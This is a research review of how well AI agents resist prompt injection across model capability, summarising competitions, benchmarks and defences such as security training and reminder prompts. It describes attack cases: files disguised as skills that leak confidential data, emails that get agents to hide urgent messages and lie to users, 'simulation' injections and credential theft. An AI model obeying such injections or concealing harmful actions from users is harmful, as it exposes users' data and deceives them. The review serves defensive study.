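The disagreement is largely about what a test with no successful attacks can prove. If real scenarios and attacks were drawn at random from the same source as the 129 test scenarios, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% per scenario. But real attackers look for whatever the test left out, and a margin of error calculated from the 129 scenarios doesn't cover new types of attack.

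Anthropic calls its browser test adaptive, but it describes environments that already contain attacks, not a new search for injections that could defeat Opus 5 and auto mode together. When Google DeepMind searched again for attacks with a defence in place, it often found weaknesses that the older attacks had missed.

Attackers can find a route through a product even when its model has done well in tests. Opus 4.5, an earlier Claude model, was Anthropic's most resistant when it came out. VentureBeat reports that days after Claude Cowork launched, PromptArmor got it to leak a user's confidential files while it was running Opus 4.5. The injection was in a file disguised as instructions for a useful skill. Cowork's network restrictions didn't stop the leak, because the data went out through an Anthropic address that the restrictions allowed.

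Tests may also exaggerate the danger. Anthropic notes that its automated attackers practise on the test scenarios and get many attempts, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target is set up and risks detection with every failure. That makes a low attack success rate more reassuring, particularly for an ordinary user whom nobody has singled out. These obstacles offer less protection against an attacker who can buy the same product and practise on a private copy of the task.

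Anthropic has previously invited outsiders to attack its latest models directly and paid them for the weaknesses they found. It was still setting up such a programme for Opus 5 when it published that model's card.

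## Do more capable models resist injection better when many are compared?

Google DeepMind compared six of its own models. Larger comparisons, of 13 to 22 models from several developers, suggest that attacks succeed slightly less often on more capable models, but the link is weak and may be due to chance. A model's developer has been a better guide to its resistance than its score on a test of general ability.

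### Early tests in which larger models did worse

Language models usually get better at a task as they grow. Researchers call the opposite pattern inverse scaling, and prompt injection was an early example. In the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find such tasks, larger models more often followed an instruction planted in text that they were only supposed to repeat or capitalise.

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection*, looked for the same effect in translation. They asked models from six families to translate questions, and before each question they put a sentence telling the model to answer it instead. They measured resistance by counting question marks, because a translated question ends in one and an answer usually doesn't.

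OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models resisted best at medium sizes when translating from English into German or French, and the largest versions did much worse. Llama 2 also got worse with size when translating into English, but including a single sample translation in the prompt removed the effect. Two later OpenAI models, no larger than the largest GPT-3, reversed the trend. Sun and Miceli-Barone think training on code or on following instructions may have helped these two models. Google's T5 models showed no clear trend. The effect of size therefore depended on a model's training and on the prompt. The study tested only one injection, on models without tools.

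In AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues extended the question to agents. They plotted ten models by the share of ordinary tasks they completed and the share of attacks that succeeded, and found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. They called this a form of inverse scaling, though perhaps not a surprising one, since weak models often failed at the attacker's task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already an exception. It completed the most tasks, yet combined utility and security better than GPT-4o, which completed nearly as many.

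DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much more capable model from 2026, is also an exception to the pattern. Ma and colleagues found that it completed 89.5% of its tasks without an attack. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded on it less than 10% of the time, compared with 47.7% on GPT-4o in 2024. The text of that attack had been public for two years, so DeepSeek may have trained its model on similar examples. A filter called PIGuard stopped the standard attack completely but cut the model's utility to 54.4%. Adaptive attacks still succeeded in 8.2% of cases with the filter in place.

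### Twenty-two models in a public competition

Results from one fixed attack text may not hold against attackers who keep trying new ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan held in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models from eight companies, in 44 scenarios, and participants didn't know which model they were attacking. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every scenario.

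Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks, in which the participant played the user. For attacks seeking confidential information, the rates were 29.8% and 7.8%. A session could presumably include several attempts, which would explain why these rates are so much higher than 3.4%.

Zou and colleagues replayed successful attacks against other models and compared each model's average failure rate with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Models with higher scores tended to fail less often, but there were many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar ability but very different resistance. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it was not proportionally more secure. Newer models were hardly more resistant than older ones. Letting a model reason before acting helped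 Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and made almost no difference to o3-mini.

These comparisons combine direct and indirect attacks, so a model could do well in them mainly by refusing users' own requests.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan later held a competition limited to indirect injections. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models over three weeks, competing for a share of $40,000. Gray Swan designed the 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The agent used tools such as online shopping or home controls in 18 scenarios, wrote code in 15, and operated a graphical interface in eight.

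In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary.

An attack normally succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action, which a program checked, and its reply to the user hid that anything had gone wrong, which a language model judged. Nine of the 41 scenarios used only one of these checks. In some scenarios, the agent also had to give the user a false explanation. Most people read an agent's final answer and not its long record of tool calls, so they can miss an attack that the answer doesn't reveal.

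Participants had advantages that a real attacker would lack. They could read the conversation up to that point, knew which action they needed the agent to take, and could watch it respond before trying again. Gray Swan also asked developers to turn off any filters around their models. On the other hand, the success rate is a share of all attempts, so beginners' first guesses lower it. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating anyone's risk.

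Attackers succeeded in 8,648 attempts (3.2%) and hijacked every model at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results exclude four scenarios from a trial round. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37 remaining scenarios, and Opus 4.5 in 13. Much of Gemini's high rate came from operating graphical interfaces, where attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time.

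The rule about hiding the attack affects the comparison. Dziemian and colleagues also report the share of harmful actions that came with an acceptable cover-up. Dividing the overall success rate by this share gives a rough rate of harmful actions, whether or not the agent hid them.

| Model | Successful attempts | Harmful actions that the agent also hid | Attempts that led to a harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
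| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | about 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | about 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | about 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | about 53% | about 16% |

Under the competition's rules, attacks succeeded 2.6 times as often on Haiku 4.5 as on Opus 4.5. For harmful actions of any kind, the ratio was only about 1.5. Part of Opus 4.5's advantage came from telling the user what had happened, or at least not hiding it. That helps when an action can be undone, but it can't recall an email already sent to the attacker.

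### Attacks that work on other models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine from each combination of model and scenario. They ran these attacks on all 13 models from the competition and on two others. They recorded the results in a transfer matrix, a grid in which each row is the model an attack first worked on and each column is a model they tested it on.

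| Attacks that first worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | (same model) | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | more than 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

In the matrix, attacks that defeated the most resistant model usually worked on the others too, while attacks that defeated a vulnerable model rarely worked on a resistant one. This asymmetry suggests that the models share many weaknesses and that the resistant ones have fewer of them. If the models' weaknesses were unrelated, attacks would transfer poorly in both directions.

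Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the attacks on resistant models exploit something more fundamental in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is selection, since only an unusually strong injection gets past Opus 4.5, and the ones that did are likely to be strong against other models too. There were only 44 of them, and participants could adapt an idea from one model to another, which would make transfer look easier. Under either explanation, an attacker who doesn't know which model a victim uses can practise on the most resistant one available and expect a good chance of success on the rest.

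A group of 63 nearly identical injections, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, followed 16% of the selected attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison puts Gemini 2.5 Pro at a disadvantage because participants had developed 344 of the attacks on it. But even if all 344 worked again, at least 37% of the other attacks must have worked on it too. The newer and more capable model therefore resisted these attacks much better, but nobody had tried to develop attacks against it.

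### How much can 13 models show?

Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Models with higher scores tended to have lower attack success rates (r = −0.31). This linear relationship accounts for about a tenth of the variation in attack success rates between models (r² ≈ 0.10).

The p-value was 0.3. If capability and resistance were unrelated, a sample of 13 models would still produce a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time. It would be a mistake to conclude that there is no relationship, because 13 models are too few to reveal anything but a strong one. A standard method for finding the range of plausible correlations is to transform r into a quantity z that has a roughly normal distribution:

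z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

- For r = −0.31, z is −0.32.
- With n = 13 models, the standard error is 1/√10, or about 0.32.
- The 95% interval for z is −0.32 ± 1.96 × 0.32, or about −0.94 to +0.30.
- Transforming both ends back gives correlations from about −0.74 to +0.29.

The competition's interval is wide enough that more capable models could be anywhere from much harder to hijack, with capability accounting for more than half of the variation, to slightly easier to hijack. Researchers would need about 80 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.31.

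Even this interval is probably too narrow. The calculation treats the 13 models as independent, but three came from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and two from Amazon, and models from the same company share training methods and data. The GPQA scores came mainly from separate tests by the research group Epoch AI, which may have used different settings from the competition, where Gray Swan turned off extended reasoning for most of the models.

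Models with nearly the same GPQA score could have very different attack success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85%, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The Claude and GPT-5 models had low rates as a group. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability.

Within the Claude family, resistance rose with capability, from Haiku 4.5 through Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. Comparing models from one company removes many differences between companies, but three models would fall into that order by chance one time in six. Haiku 4.5 also ran with extended reasoning, while the other two did not. The pattern has not held in all of Anthropic's later tests, since Opus 5 resisted attacks better than the more capable Mythos 5. Of Amazon's two models, the more capable Nova 2 Lite was also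 more resistant than Nova 1 Premier.

### Nineteen models on the command line

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) made a similar comparison using attacks prepared in advance. The agent works on a command line, where it can read files, install software and contact other computers. It has 40 ordinary jobs, such as fixing a bug or organising files, and the researchers plant instructions in material it is likely to read while doing them. Of the 56 attacks they wrote, 11 try to steal data such as passwords or access keys. The others include giving an attacker administrator rights and installing malicious software.

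The 19 models completed 26,220 test runs without defences. GPT-4o mini read the record of each run and judged whether the injection had changed what the agent did. By this measure, the average attack success rate was 19.6%. The average was 15.4% when a program instead checked for concrete evidence, such as a changed password file.

People labelled a sample of 219 runs and thought the agent had followed the injection in 60 of them. The judge, GPT-4o mini, missed 24 of those 60. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the judge probably did better overall, but the true attack success rates may still be higher than the published ones.

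The families showed no common pattern.

| Family | Models, from smaller or less capable to larger or more capable | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-Nano, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 | 8.4%, 26.3%, 12.6% |
| Qwen | Qwen3 4B, Qwen2.5 14B, Qwen2.5 32B | 10.4%, 20.9%, 25.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash-Lite, Flash | 17.6%, 23.2% |
| Llama | 3.2 3B, 3.1 8B | 29.9%, 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 12B, 27B | 18.7%, 13.8% |

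Attacks succeeded three times as often on GPT-5 as on the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as a necessary step in its job and carried it out. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user would have had little reason to complain. The newer GPT-5.4 resisted attacks much better than GPT-5 by the judge's measure. The gap was smaller by the program's measure, with attacks succeeding 19.6% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 25.8% on GPT-5.

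Small differences in the table mean little, because the models were not all tested on the same mix of tasks and attacks, and Qwen3 4B belongs to a newer generation than the larger Qwen models.

Nguyen and colleagues report a correlation of −0.28 between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. This is close to the Arena's −0.31, but their plot covers only 16 of the 19 models. The same calculation as before gives a 95% interval from about −0.68 to +0.25.

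Two flaws in the plot probably make the benefit of capability look larger than it was. It omits two highly capable models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Their average attack success rate was 19.5%, almost exactly the average for all the models, so including them would probably have moved the correlation closer to zero. The plot also includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but often stopped early because it reached the researchers' spending limit for each run. The researchers warn against treating its low rate as evidence of resistance, but the correlation still includes it as a capable model that attackers rarely hijacked.

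Nguyen and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often on models that took more steps when not under attack (correlation about 0.50). Among runs of the same model, longer ones were no more vulnerable, so run length itself doesn't seem to increase the risk.

The software around a model could matter as much as the model. The researchers took attacks that had worked in their own simple agent and repeated them with the same models in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Only 102 of 456 (22.4%) worked again. Some of the rest would probably have failed on a second try in any software, as many did when Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks on the same model. But attacks didn't always carry over best on the models that were most vulnerable in the simple agent, so a ranking from one agent may not apply to another.

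### Defences on the command line

Nguyen and colleagues tested several defences on five models. They chose 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents had been especially vulnerable, because a defence can only help where attacks would otherwise succeed. Without a defence, attacks therefore succeeded far more often on average than in the main test.

| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
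| None | 58.2% |
| Repeated instruction to obey only the user's original request | 14.3% |
| Labels around everything the agent reads | 25.7% |
| Rewording everything the agent reads | 41.9% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard, a safety classifier | 43.8% |

The defence with the least overhead worked best. It put the user's request in brackets, instructed the agent to follow only that request, and repeated the reminder each time the agent read something. Its effect on ordinary work varied by model. With the reminder, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 42.4 percentage points more of its tasks, while Gemma 3 12B completed 16.9 points fewer. Another defence, rewording the text, made attacks more successful on GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 14B.

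The two classifiers did poorly, perhaps because their developers built them to recognise harmful conversations, not instructions disguised as part of a software project. The averages aren't exactly comparable, because the researchers did not run every defence on every task.

The researchers also adapted two defences that limit an agent's actions in advance, Progent and CaMeL, to their command-line agent. Neither clearly reduced attack success on any model. With Progent, the attack success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. Both defences were designed for agents with separate, clearly defined tools, and the researchers warn that these results don't apply to every version of either defence.

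Nobody rewrote the 56 attacks to get around a defence, whereas DeepMind's attack software did rewrite its attacks. The 14.3% should therefore be read as the success rate of old attacks against a new defence.

### Newer models in control of robots

More capable models showed no advantage in a November 2026 comparison. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) reports that attacks on coding agents that control robots succeeded more often with GPT-6 Sol than with GPT-6.1 Terra. The overall success rate covers harmful user requests and other safety tests as well as injections.

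Indirect injections in emails, software updates and other material succeeded between 81.82% and 90.91% of the time in all five combinations of model and reasoning effort. These percentages equal 9 and 10 out of 11, so the best and worst results may differ by a single test case. The test shows that current models can be very easy to hijack in an unfamiliar setting, but it can't show which is safest.

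### Mistakes instead of attacks

An agent can also go wrong without any attacker, because its information is incomplete or out of date. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models on this related kind of robustness. They took 25 tasks from each of two collections, one covering banking, consulting and law and the other covering everyday software. They then altered the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the tool descriptions by removing necessary information, adding irrelevant material or introducing errors.

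On average, the models scored 21.8% below their normal scores on the professional tasks and 26.4% below on the software tasks. More capable models tended to lose less. The three most capable, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, lost less than half as much on average as the other seven. But with only ten models, the relationship was not statistically significant on either set of tasks.

The exceptions were large here too. DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash differ by one point on the capability index that Xu and colleagues used, but on the professional tasks Pro lost 4.4% of its score and Flash lost 46.6%. Kimi K3 was the most robust model on those tasks, losing 2.5%, but it lost 28.1% on the software tasks.

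Xu and colleagues examined 30 runs, covering 13 tasks, in which Flash failed after a change although it had completed the unchanged task. In 27 of them, its output never mentioned that anything might be wrong, and it never raised the possibility that someone had altered its information. An agent that accepts whatever it reads could plausibly also be easier to hijack, but this study didn't test that. A false figure in a document isn't an instruction, so a model that handles such errors well might still obey an injected one.

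### Comparing developers

Companies differ both in how capable their models are and in how much they train them to resist injections. A comparison across companies therefore measures the effects of both at once. The invented example below shows how misleading this can be.

| Model | Developer | Ability score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 60 | 20% |
| A2 | A | 70 | 25% |
| B1 | B | 80 | 5% |
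| B2 | B | 90 | 10% |

Within each company, the more capable model is easier to hijack, yet the correlation across all four models is −0.71, which seems to show that capability protects them. This happens because Developer B makes more capable models and also trains them harder against attacks. The opposite error is equally possible. If the company with the most capable models neglected security, a real benefit of capability might not appear in the overall figures.

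Competitions can widen the differences in how developers train their models. After the Arena, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the successful attacks on its own models. A developer that trains on these attacks can make its next model more resistant without making it more capable, and developers that receive no such data can't do the same.

Comparisons across developers still help someone choosing a model, who needs to know how resistant it is and not why. They also show that high capability doesn't guarantee security, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both highly capable and often hijacked. But they can't show what would happen if a company made its next model more capable without changing its security training.

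Separating the two effects requires models that differ in only one of them. Nguyen and colleagues came close to this with Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama that Meta trained to ignore injected instructions. They tested versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, alongside the ordinary Llama model each was based on.

| Size | Ordinary Llama | With security training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 25.8% | 11.5% |
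| 70 billion parameters | 29.6% | 7.8% |

Security training cut the attack success rate by more than half at both model sizes. Making the model almost nine times as large had no clear effect in this test. The larger model did slightly worse than the smaller one without the training and slightly better with it, but both differences are small enough to be chance. The test used a fixed set of attacks, however, and people in the Arena still managed to hijack the 70-billion-parameter version.

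## Why would capability make a model easier or harder to hijack?

Once an agent has read an injection, a leak takes two steps. The model has to act on the injection, and it then has to carry out the attacker's task without a disabling mistake. The probability of a leak is the product of the two:

P(leak) = P(follows the injection) × P(completes the attack, given that it follows)

Greater capability can push these factors in opposite directions, as three invented models show.

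| Model | Follows the injection | Completes the attack | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Strong, no security training | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Strong, with security training | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.019 |

The first two models are equally easy to hijack, but the strong one leaks nearly five times as often because it makes fewer mistakes. A company that replaced the weak model with the strong one would have to cut the first factor from 0.60 to about 0.13 to keep the leak rate the same.

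### Attempted and completed attacks

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured the two steps separately for browser agents, using private copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a code-sharing site. The user asks for something simple, such as a thumbs-up on a post. The attacker can only post and comment like any other visitor, and wants the agent to do something else, such as delete a project or send an access key to an outside address. A language model judged whether the agent had turned away from the user's task, and a program checked whether the attacker's goal had been achieved. Each rate covers 84 cases.

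| Model | Began to follow the injection | Completed the attack | Completed, as a share of those begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 6.0% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6% | 3.6% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 42.9% | 3.6% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 34.5% | 2.4% | 7% |

Evtimov and colleagues reviewed GPT-4o's records by hand and found that its first action served the attacker in nearly half the cases. It then sometimes returned to the user's task, but often clicked on things that helped neither the attacker nor the user. They call this "security by incompetence". The agents were not much better at doing what users asked, completing between 2% and 21% of a standard set of web tasks.

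The rows aren't a clean comparison of models, because the Claude agents worked from screenshots and o1 from a text description of each page. A second test of o1 is more informative. With some of its standing instructions moved to a different type of message, o1 followed the injection in 49 cases instead of 72, but completed attacks only fell from 14 to 13. Nearly all the hijackings the change prevented would probably have failed anyway. A defence can therefore improve the first factor while barely reducing leaks.

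Later agents have lost much of this accidental protection. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested computer-use agents against attacks that included stealing files. Every agent attempted more attacks than it completed, and one attempted 92.5%. In a more realistic version, where the agent had to find its own way to the page with the injection, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 83% of the attacks, and Opus 4.6, a stronger model with better defences, completed 50%. This drop fits the third row of the invented table, although Anthropic's own computer-use results show the opposite trend, from tests that changed between the two models.

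Testers can measure the second factor, the agent's ability to complete the attacker's task, by having the user request that task directly, without any injection. If an agent can't upload a file when its user asks, it won't be able to upload one for an attacker.

### Following instructions too well

*Silent Egress* (2026), a study of data leaks from agents that open web links, suggests that larger models could be at greater risk. Larger models call tools more reliably, follow instructions more closely, including injected ones, have room for longer injections and can work through attacks with several steps. The study used a Qwen model with seven billion parameters and tested no larger models.

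Most of those points concern the second factor. Only closer instruction-following is clearly relevant to the first, and it doesn't always make a model easier to hijack. If the developer has told the model never to act on instructions found in an email, it can't obey both the developer and an injection in an email. A model that follows instructions more closely might then resist better, provided it has learned whose instructions take priority. The argument that it would be easier to hijack applies to a model that has learned to follow instructions regardless of who wrote them.

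Tests of Qwen-Flash, a model whose written reasoning can be switched on or off, provide some evidence that capability can make a model easier to hijack. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded more often with reasoning on in nearly every comparison. With one plain injection in AgentDojo's banking setting, the success rate rose from 33% to 66%. The paper's explanation is that reasoning made the model better at carrying out the attacker's goals but no better at detecting them. That is plausible, but the figures count only completed attacks, so they can't show which of these abilities changed.

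A direct test would train one base model on ordinary instructions for increasing lengths of time, with no examples of injections, and record at each stage how often it attempted the attacker's task. If attempts rose as the model got better at following users' instructions, the first factor would be getting worse, and not just the second.

### More access, longer tasks and questions to the user

The two-factor formula applies once an agent has read an injection. Capability also affects how often agents read injections, because people give a competent agent more accounts and longer jobs. If the strong, trained model in the invented example read seven injections, each with an independent 1.9% chance of success, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.981⁷, or about 12.6%. That is slightly more than the weak model's risk from a single injection.

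Task length may matter only because longer tasks expose the model to more injections, since Nguyen and colleagues found no extra risk in longer runs of the same model. A tester could separate the two effects by giving one model tasks of different lengths with one injection each, then keeping the length fixed and varying the number of injections.

A good agent also asks when a request is unclear. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, tested whether asking creates a new weakness. The researchers took 728 combinations of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo and removed one necessary detail from each request, such as a recipient or a date. The agent could not look up the detail, so it had to ask the user through a tool. The reply contained both the missing detail and the attacker's instruction. For comparison, the researchers gave the agent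 the full request and put the attack in ordinary tool output.

| Model | ASR, attack in ordinary tool output | ASR, attack in the reply to a question |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7 stayed close to zero in both conditions, so the weakness isn't an unavoidable result of asking questions.

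An attacker can't normally write the user's replies, but *When AI Agents Ask, Attackers Can Answer* (Siegel, 2026) explains that the user might consult a document containing an injection, or another program might pass messages between the user and the agent. It's debatable how far the model is to blame, since it asked its user a question and trusted the reply, as it normally should. Attacks placed directly in the user's messages succeeded more than 60% of the time on models that almost never obeyed instructions in tool output.

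Sehwag and colleagues also separated the effect of asking a question from the effect of the route the attack took. When the attack stayed in ordinary tool output, it made little difference whether the agent had asked a question. The attack's success rate rose by 2.3 to 5.0 percentage points on the Gemini models, hardly changed on GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, and fell on DeepSeek V3.2 and the Qwen3 models. Most of the increase therefore came from the trusted route. A less capable agent that guessed the recipient instead of asking would never open this route, though it might send the email to the wrong person.

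Filtering suspicious passages out of the replies helped only partly. It reduced the attack's success rate from 24.3% to 12.3% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 35.7% to 27.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. The filter had to remove the attack but keep the missing detail, which arrived in the same message.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Capability could also make a model harder to hijack, because a stronger model should be more likely to work out what the user would not want. For example, someone who asks for a summary of unread mail almost certainly doesn't want the mail sent to a stranger. Researchers can test this idea by changing how long one model reasons without changing its training.

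In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether longer reasoning helps o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, resist attacks. In the test closest to an agent's work, the model answered a factual question using a web page where the attacker had planted instructions to output a particular word. The attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings as the model reasoned for longer. The researchers had not trained the models on these attacks, so this is good evidence that reasoning alone can help.

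Their arithmetic tests also show the two factors. The prompt told the model to ignore a marked passage, in which the attacker tried to make it give seven times the correct answer. When the model reasoned very little, the attack failed, apparently because the model couldn't follow the attacker's pattern. The attack succeeded more often with a little more reasoning, but with more still, the model recognised that it should ignore the passage, and the success rate fell towards zero.

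Longer reasoning didn't help against every attack:

- When attackers reworded requests for harmful information so that they looked innocent, they kept succeeding within a few attempts. It was often unclear whether the answer broke any rule.
- A "think less" attack got the model to shorten its reasoning, which worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.
- Some models got caught in long, unproductive reasoning, which the researchers call "nerd sniping". At most effort settings, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical ones.

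The failure on ambiguous requests matters most for email agents. It is easy to recognise that an order to print an unrelated word isn't part of the task, but a request to forward an invoice might be. Rahman and Kim's reframed attacks worked because they looked like a routine step. Zaremba and colleagues say that reasoning helps a model apply its rules to unfamiliar cases. But reasoning doesn't supply the rules or teach the model to tell data from instructions, and Ye and colleagues showed how unreliable models can be at telling the two apart.

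In their July 2025 reply, *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues found the same benefit in 12 smaller open models when they looked only at the final answer. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions with up to 100 reasoning tokens, and about 75% with up to 16,000. The prompts explicitly told the models to ignore such instructions.

The result reversed when they checked the reasoning itself. On that measure, the resistance of one 14-billion-parameter model fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. They give a simple probability argument for this. If every token has at least a small chance p of revealing something the attacker wants, the chance that it appears somewhere in L tokens is at least

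1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

which approaches 1 as L grows. The argument depends on p never falling to zero, and a model that has firmly rejected an injection may not keep running that risk.

A model's reasoning is a serious problem if the attacker can read it and wants a secret from the prompt. In an indirect injection, the attacker usually needs the agent to take an action, and Wu and colleagues accept that the reversal matters less there. It still matters if the agent can call tools while reasoning. They simulated this by letting models write tool calls into their reasoning, and the share of attacks that Phi-4-reasoning resisted fell from 100% to about 87% with longer reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the attacker wouldn't stop such a call from sending data.

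Newer evidence suggests that reasoning gives little protection against an attacker trained against the target model. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a language model to write injections for GPT-5.6 Terra, then tested it against Terra at three reasoning settings on *AgentDyn*'s tasks.

| Reasoning effort | Success on one attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
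| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

The attacker was not retrained for each level of effort, and an adaptive test at every level might show an even smaller benefit. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8, extended thinking made attacks less successful in coding and more successful in the browser, so the effect may also depend on the type of agent.

Recognising an injection may not be enough for a model to resist it. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) examined when agents, mostly small open models, decide to obey an injection. Without reasoning, the outcome was largely fixed once the model had read the injection, but with reasoning, part of the decision came later. The model discussed the injection early in most of the runs where it ended up obeying, and in nearly half of those where it resisted. A monitor that only checks whether the model has noticed the injection would therefore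 poorly predict what the agent will do.

### Sticking to the user's goal without an attacker

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test without injections. It uses nine imitation online marketplaces in which one product fits the user's request best. In one version, the site steers shoppers toward other products with sponsored placements, late fees, urgency messages and similar techniques, while the products and the request stay the same. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time without the steering and 17.3% with it.

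More reasoning helped a great deal on the main shopping site. With steering on, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best product 51.7% of the time at low effort and 90.0% at high effort. GPT-5.5 rose from 11.7% at low effort to 50.0% at medium, then levelled off at 48.3%. More capable GPT-5.6 models also did better, with low-effort scores of 0% for Luna, 11.7% for Terra and 51.7% for Sol.

The benefit disappeared in a larger shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. Without steering, Sol at high effort still found the best product 90% of the time. With steering, it failed to find it in all 50 attempts, each time buying an acceptable product from the first page. Its score rose to 80% when Li and colleagues gave it a procedure for committing to the user's goals in advance and checking its decision before paying.

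These agents failed because they stopped looking too soon or accepted the shop's presentation of a product. Nobody planted an instruction, so the results can't show whether the same models would obey one. The results do support the idea that stronger models can be better at keeping to a user's goal, within limits.

To test that idea on injections, researchers could give a weak and a strong model a full statement of what the user wants and doesn't want. If the strong model normally resists better because it infers this for itself, the statement should help the weak model more and narrow the gap in resistance. If the gap stays the same, it probably has another cause, such as training.

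### Learning more from security training

Capability might also help by making security training more effective. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) produced the security-trained Llama models in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, using a method they describe in *Meta-SecAlign*. They insert a random instruction into a piece of data and train the model to prefer the answer to the user's request over the answer to the inserted instruction. The model writes both answers itself before training begins, so that training changes its style as little as possible.

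On AgentDojo, this reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama 3.3 70B from 14.7% to 1.9%. A comparison of two Qwen models of different sizes is relevant to the question of capability.

| Model | ASR without the training | ASR with the training | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 3.4% | 0.7% | 79% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 26.7% | 2.2% | 92% |

Without the training, attacks succeeded about eight times as often on the larger model. The training removed most of that difference and prevented a larger share of the attacks on the larger model. This is close to the invented example, but the two models differ in generation as well as size.

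Security training can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. In one version of the training, the researchers always put the inserted instruction at the end of the data. The model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in AgentDojo was often the user's request. Attacks never succeeded against it, but it completed only 15.5% of its tasks. Varying the inserted instruction's position raised the completion rate to 84.5%.

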